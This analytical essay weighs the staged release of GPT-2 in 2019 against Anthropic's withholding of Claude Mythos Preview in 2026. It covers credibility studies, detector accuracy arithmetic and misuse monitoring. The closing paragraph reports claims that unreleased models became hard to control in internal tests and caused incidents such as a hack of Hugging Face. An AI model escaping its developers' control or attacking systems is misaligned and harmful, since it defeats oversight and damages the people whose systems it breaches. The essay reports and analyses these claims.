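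The decision could have been both a precaution and publicity unless OpenAI advertised a danger it did not believe in, and the evidence is mostly against that. Zelikman welcomed the attention, under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He thought it better to argue about publication over a model with limited consequences than to wait for a more dangerous one. When a reader defended OpenAI on similar grounds, Lipton replied in the comments that a serious discussion of malicious uses was worth having, but that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle".

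Lipton's complaint is about the kind of publicity, which OpenAI could have changed without putting the weights online in February. It could have briefed independent researchers alongside the journalists, published tests of whether GPT-2's text fooled readers, and set a date for full release as well as for further discussion.

The publicity worked against the precaution in one respect. Howard observed that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that it can be done at all. The announcement showed that such a model could be built, both to every laboratory that could afford the computing and to anyone who might want to abuse the result. If OpenAI had cared only about delaying misuse, it would have done better to publish nothing. It accepted a shorter delay in order to warn people, which was reasonable only if they used the time to prepare.

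## Did staged release work, and how does it look now?

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, nearly nine months after announcing it. During that time, OpenAI tested some of what it had only guessed in February, such as whether readers would believe the model's text.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | The paper and sampling code |
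| May | 355M | A collection of text written by all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774M | A first report on the model's effects, and a standard contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5B | An updated report and a better detector |

OpenAI also gave four research groups access under a contract or through a secure interface, according to Solaiman and colleagues. This partly met EFF's request for academic access. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full version "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M version led it to reconsider. This gave critics an approximate version of the end date they had asked for in February.

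### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article, had it write the rest, and asked people whether the results were credible. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

A person chose which GPT-2 articles participants saw, to imitate a disinformation operation with human editors. Solaiman and colleagues say in one place that the person picked the best three or four of 20 articles, and in another the best two or three of 25, so participants saw between 8% and 20% of what the model wrote. The result therefore applies to propagandists who select the best articles, but not to spammers who publish everything the model writes.

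Kreps and McCain's second study was closer to how a spammer would work, because a script replaced the human editor and removed only texts with common faults, such as stray advertisements. Participants rated the stories' clarity, accuracy and believability, which the researchers combined into a credibility score out of 10. The 355M version scored 6.07, the 774M version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Some participants noticed errors or missing sources but still rated a story as credible because it sounded plausible.

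OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning is reasonable but limited, because it compares the full model only with one that OpenAI had already released. By the same reasoning, a developer could go from a harmless model to a harmful one in steps that each look small. OpenAI had not said in advance what score would make it stop.

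Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). They found that it produced fairly consistent text for each, judging mainly by vocabulary and topics. Their result shows that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone. OpenAI released the full model anyway. Withholding it would have achieved little by then, because extremists could already fine-tune the smaller versions.

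### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

OpenAI built its November detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text rather than writing it. The researchers tested it on 5,000 passages by GPT-2 and 5,000 from the web, and it classified about 95% correctly. But the share of machine-written passages on a real website would probably be much lower than the half used in the test.

Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It then flags:

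- 10,000 × 95% = 9,500 machine-written posts, correctly;
- 990,000 × 5% = 49,500 human posts, wrongly.

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged posts, or 16%, are machine-written. A website that deleted them all would be deleting mostly human writing. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. The same example shows why:

| Accuracy on both kinds | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
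|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

Short texts are even harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues found that detection accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts and the two-sentence comments that Zelikman had worried about. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people learn to evade it.

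A detector that misses most machine-written text can still be useful if it rarely flags human writing. The Middlebury researchers tested one based on GROVER, a fake-news generator similar to GPT-2. It missed most of the fine-tuned propaganda but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags 20 of an account's 1,000 messages, an investigator has good reason to suspect that the account is using a machine to write them.

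### What "no strong evidence of misuse" can show

OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage in February, but it had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning.

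Governments and serious criminal groups are much harder to watch. Solaiman and colleagues considered them the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and said that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that such a group was misusing the model, and that OpenAI would notice one time in ten. After OpenAI saw nothing, the estimate should fall only slightly:

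(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Even proof that nobody had misused GPT-2 would not show that the delay prevented misuse, because nobody can test what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. The model may have been too unreliable to be worth abusing, in which case an immediate full release would have done no harm either.

### The replications

Other people rebuilt GPT-2 well before November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, although none had yet published a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his, then changed his mind after talking to researchers. Later in August, two Brown University graduates published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

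The delay therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, longer than the couple of months Howard had counted on. Leahy's decision suggests that OpenAI's argument could persuade people who were free to ignore it. But a norm of withholding models fails as soon as one group disagrees. If five groups each independently have a 90% chance of withholding a model, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

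Companies and institutes were also divided over whether to release their models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the larger versions of GROVER, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Salesforce published its large model, CTRL, along with an analysis of its social implications. By August, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2 had.

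GROVER's creators argued for releasing large generators because GROVER was good at detecting its own text. OpenAI had better results with RoBERTa, which does not generate text. This weakens their argument, since it suggests that people building detectors need plenty of a model's output but not necessarily its weights. OpenAI had published such output in May.

By November, others had released larger language models than GPT-2, so withholding the last version could hardly have protected anyone. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

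The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes a similar 2019 verdict from Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia. She thought staged release was not very useful for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. According to The Decoder, the idea did not catch on, and companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them. The break with GPT-2 was only partial, because OpenAI also withheld the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and let customers use it through an online service.

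### Clark's reassessment

In 2024 Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the predictions he had helped make at OpenAI. He wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the abuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use had been producing low-grade content for money, which OpenAI had not listed.

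Clark's account is better evidence about the delay than OpenAI's monitoring was. If withholding GPT-2's weights had been preventing misuse, a wave of it should have followed when OpenAI released them in November 2019. Clark describes no such wave, so the delay probably prevented little misuse, although he could have missed quiet use by a government as well.

Clark thought OpenAI had made a mistake by imagining what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few organisations had comparable skills, and abuse became common only when companies offered interfaces that anyone could use. He also regretted that OpenAI had done too few experiments and had, for example, warned about impersonation without testing it. He considered the study comparing synthetic and real news articles a helpful exception.

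He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This explanation fits the Brown graduates' stated aim but is less convincing for a company like Nvidia, which had commercial reasons to build large models whatever OpenAI did.

His last objection was about cost. He started from a public estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019, the same as Howard's, and doubled it to be cautious. He put the 2024 cost at $250 and doubled that too:

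$100,000 / $500 = 200

A 200-fold fall over five years equals a 2.9-fold fall each year. At that rate, the cost would have more than halved during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls this fast. That is a strong objection to restricting a model permanently, but a short delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to fix something.

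### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, out of concern about hacking. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called it the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release a company had delayed for fear of disrupting society.

Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers had already fixed this flaw and the others Anthropic used as its main examples, so outsiders could check that they were real. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash,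 a short code computed from the details. Once the details are public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic had them in April.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model independently. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. But the defences in AISI's tests were much weaker than many in the real world. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the model's success to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

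Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own products, so "responsible disclosure" describes this release much better than it described GPT-2's.

Anthropic may have had other motives. Understanding AI noted that the company was short of computing power and that Mythos was expensive to run, at five times the price of its previous best model. Keeping the model from the public also made it harder for competitors to learn from it. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that many of his colleagues thought Mythos was about what they had expected.

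On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took this as proof that the warning had been a sales technique. He pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement before moving to Anthropic, and summed up their method as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat."

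Marcus is right that such warnings can be good for business, and that the people involved had seen this happen before. But the release of Fable 5 does not show that the warnings were insincere. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, and most about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards, only to approved partners.

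### How much time the restriction gained

Competitors caught up quickly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of AISI's ten test runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos. With so few runs, the difference means little. Security expert Schneier's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's model was generally available. Anthropic's partners had about a month's head start on the public.

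They had made some use of it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. But the flaws also have to be fixed, and in April 99% of those found by Mythos had not been.

Models with public weights took longer to catch up. In July, AISI estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. The Brown graduates needed about six months to publish their version of GPT-2, so keeping weights private can gain a company about as much time now as it did in 2019.

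By then the US government was also involved in these decisions. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. It lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

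Withholding a model from the public helps only if most of the danger comes from the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited anonymous sources who said that the companies' strongest unreleased models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.
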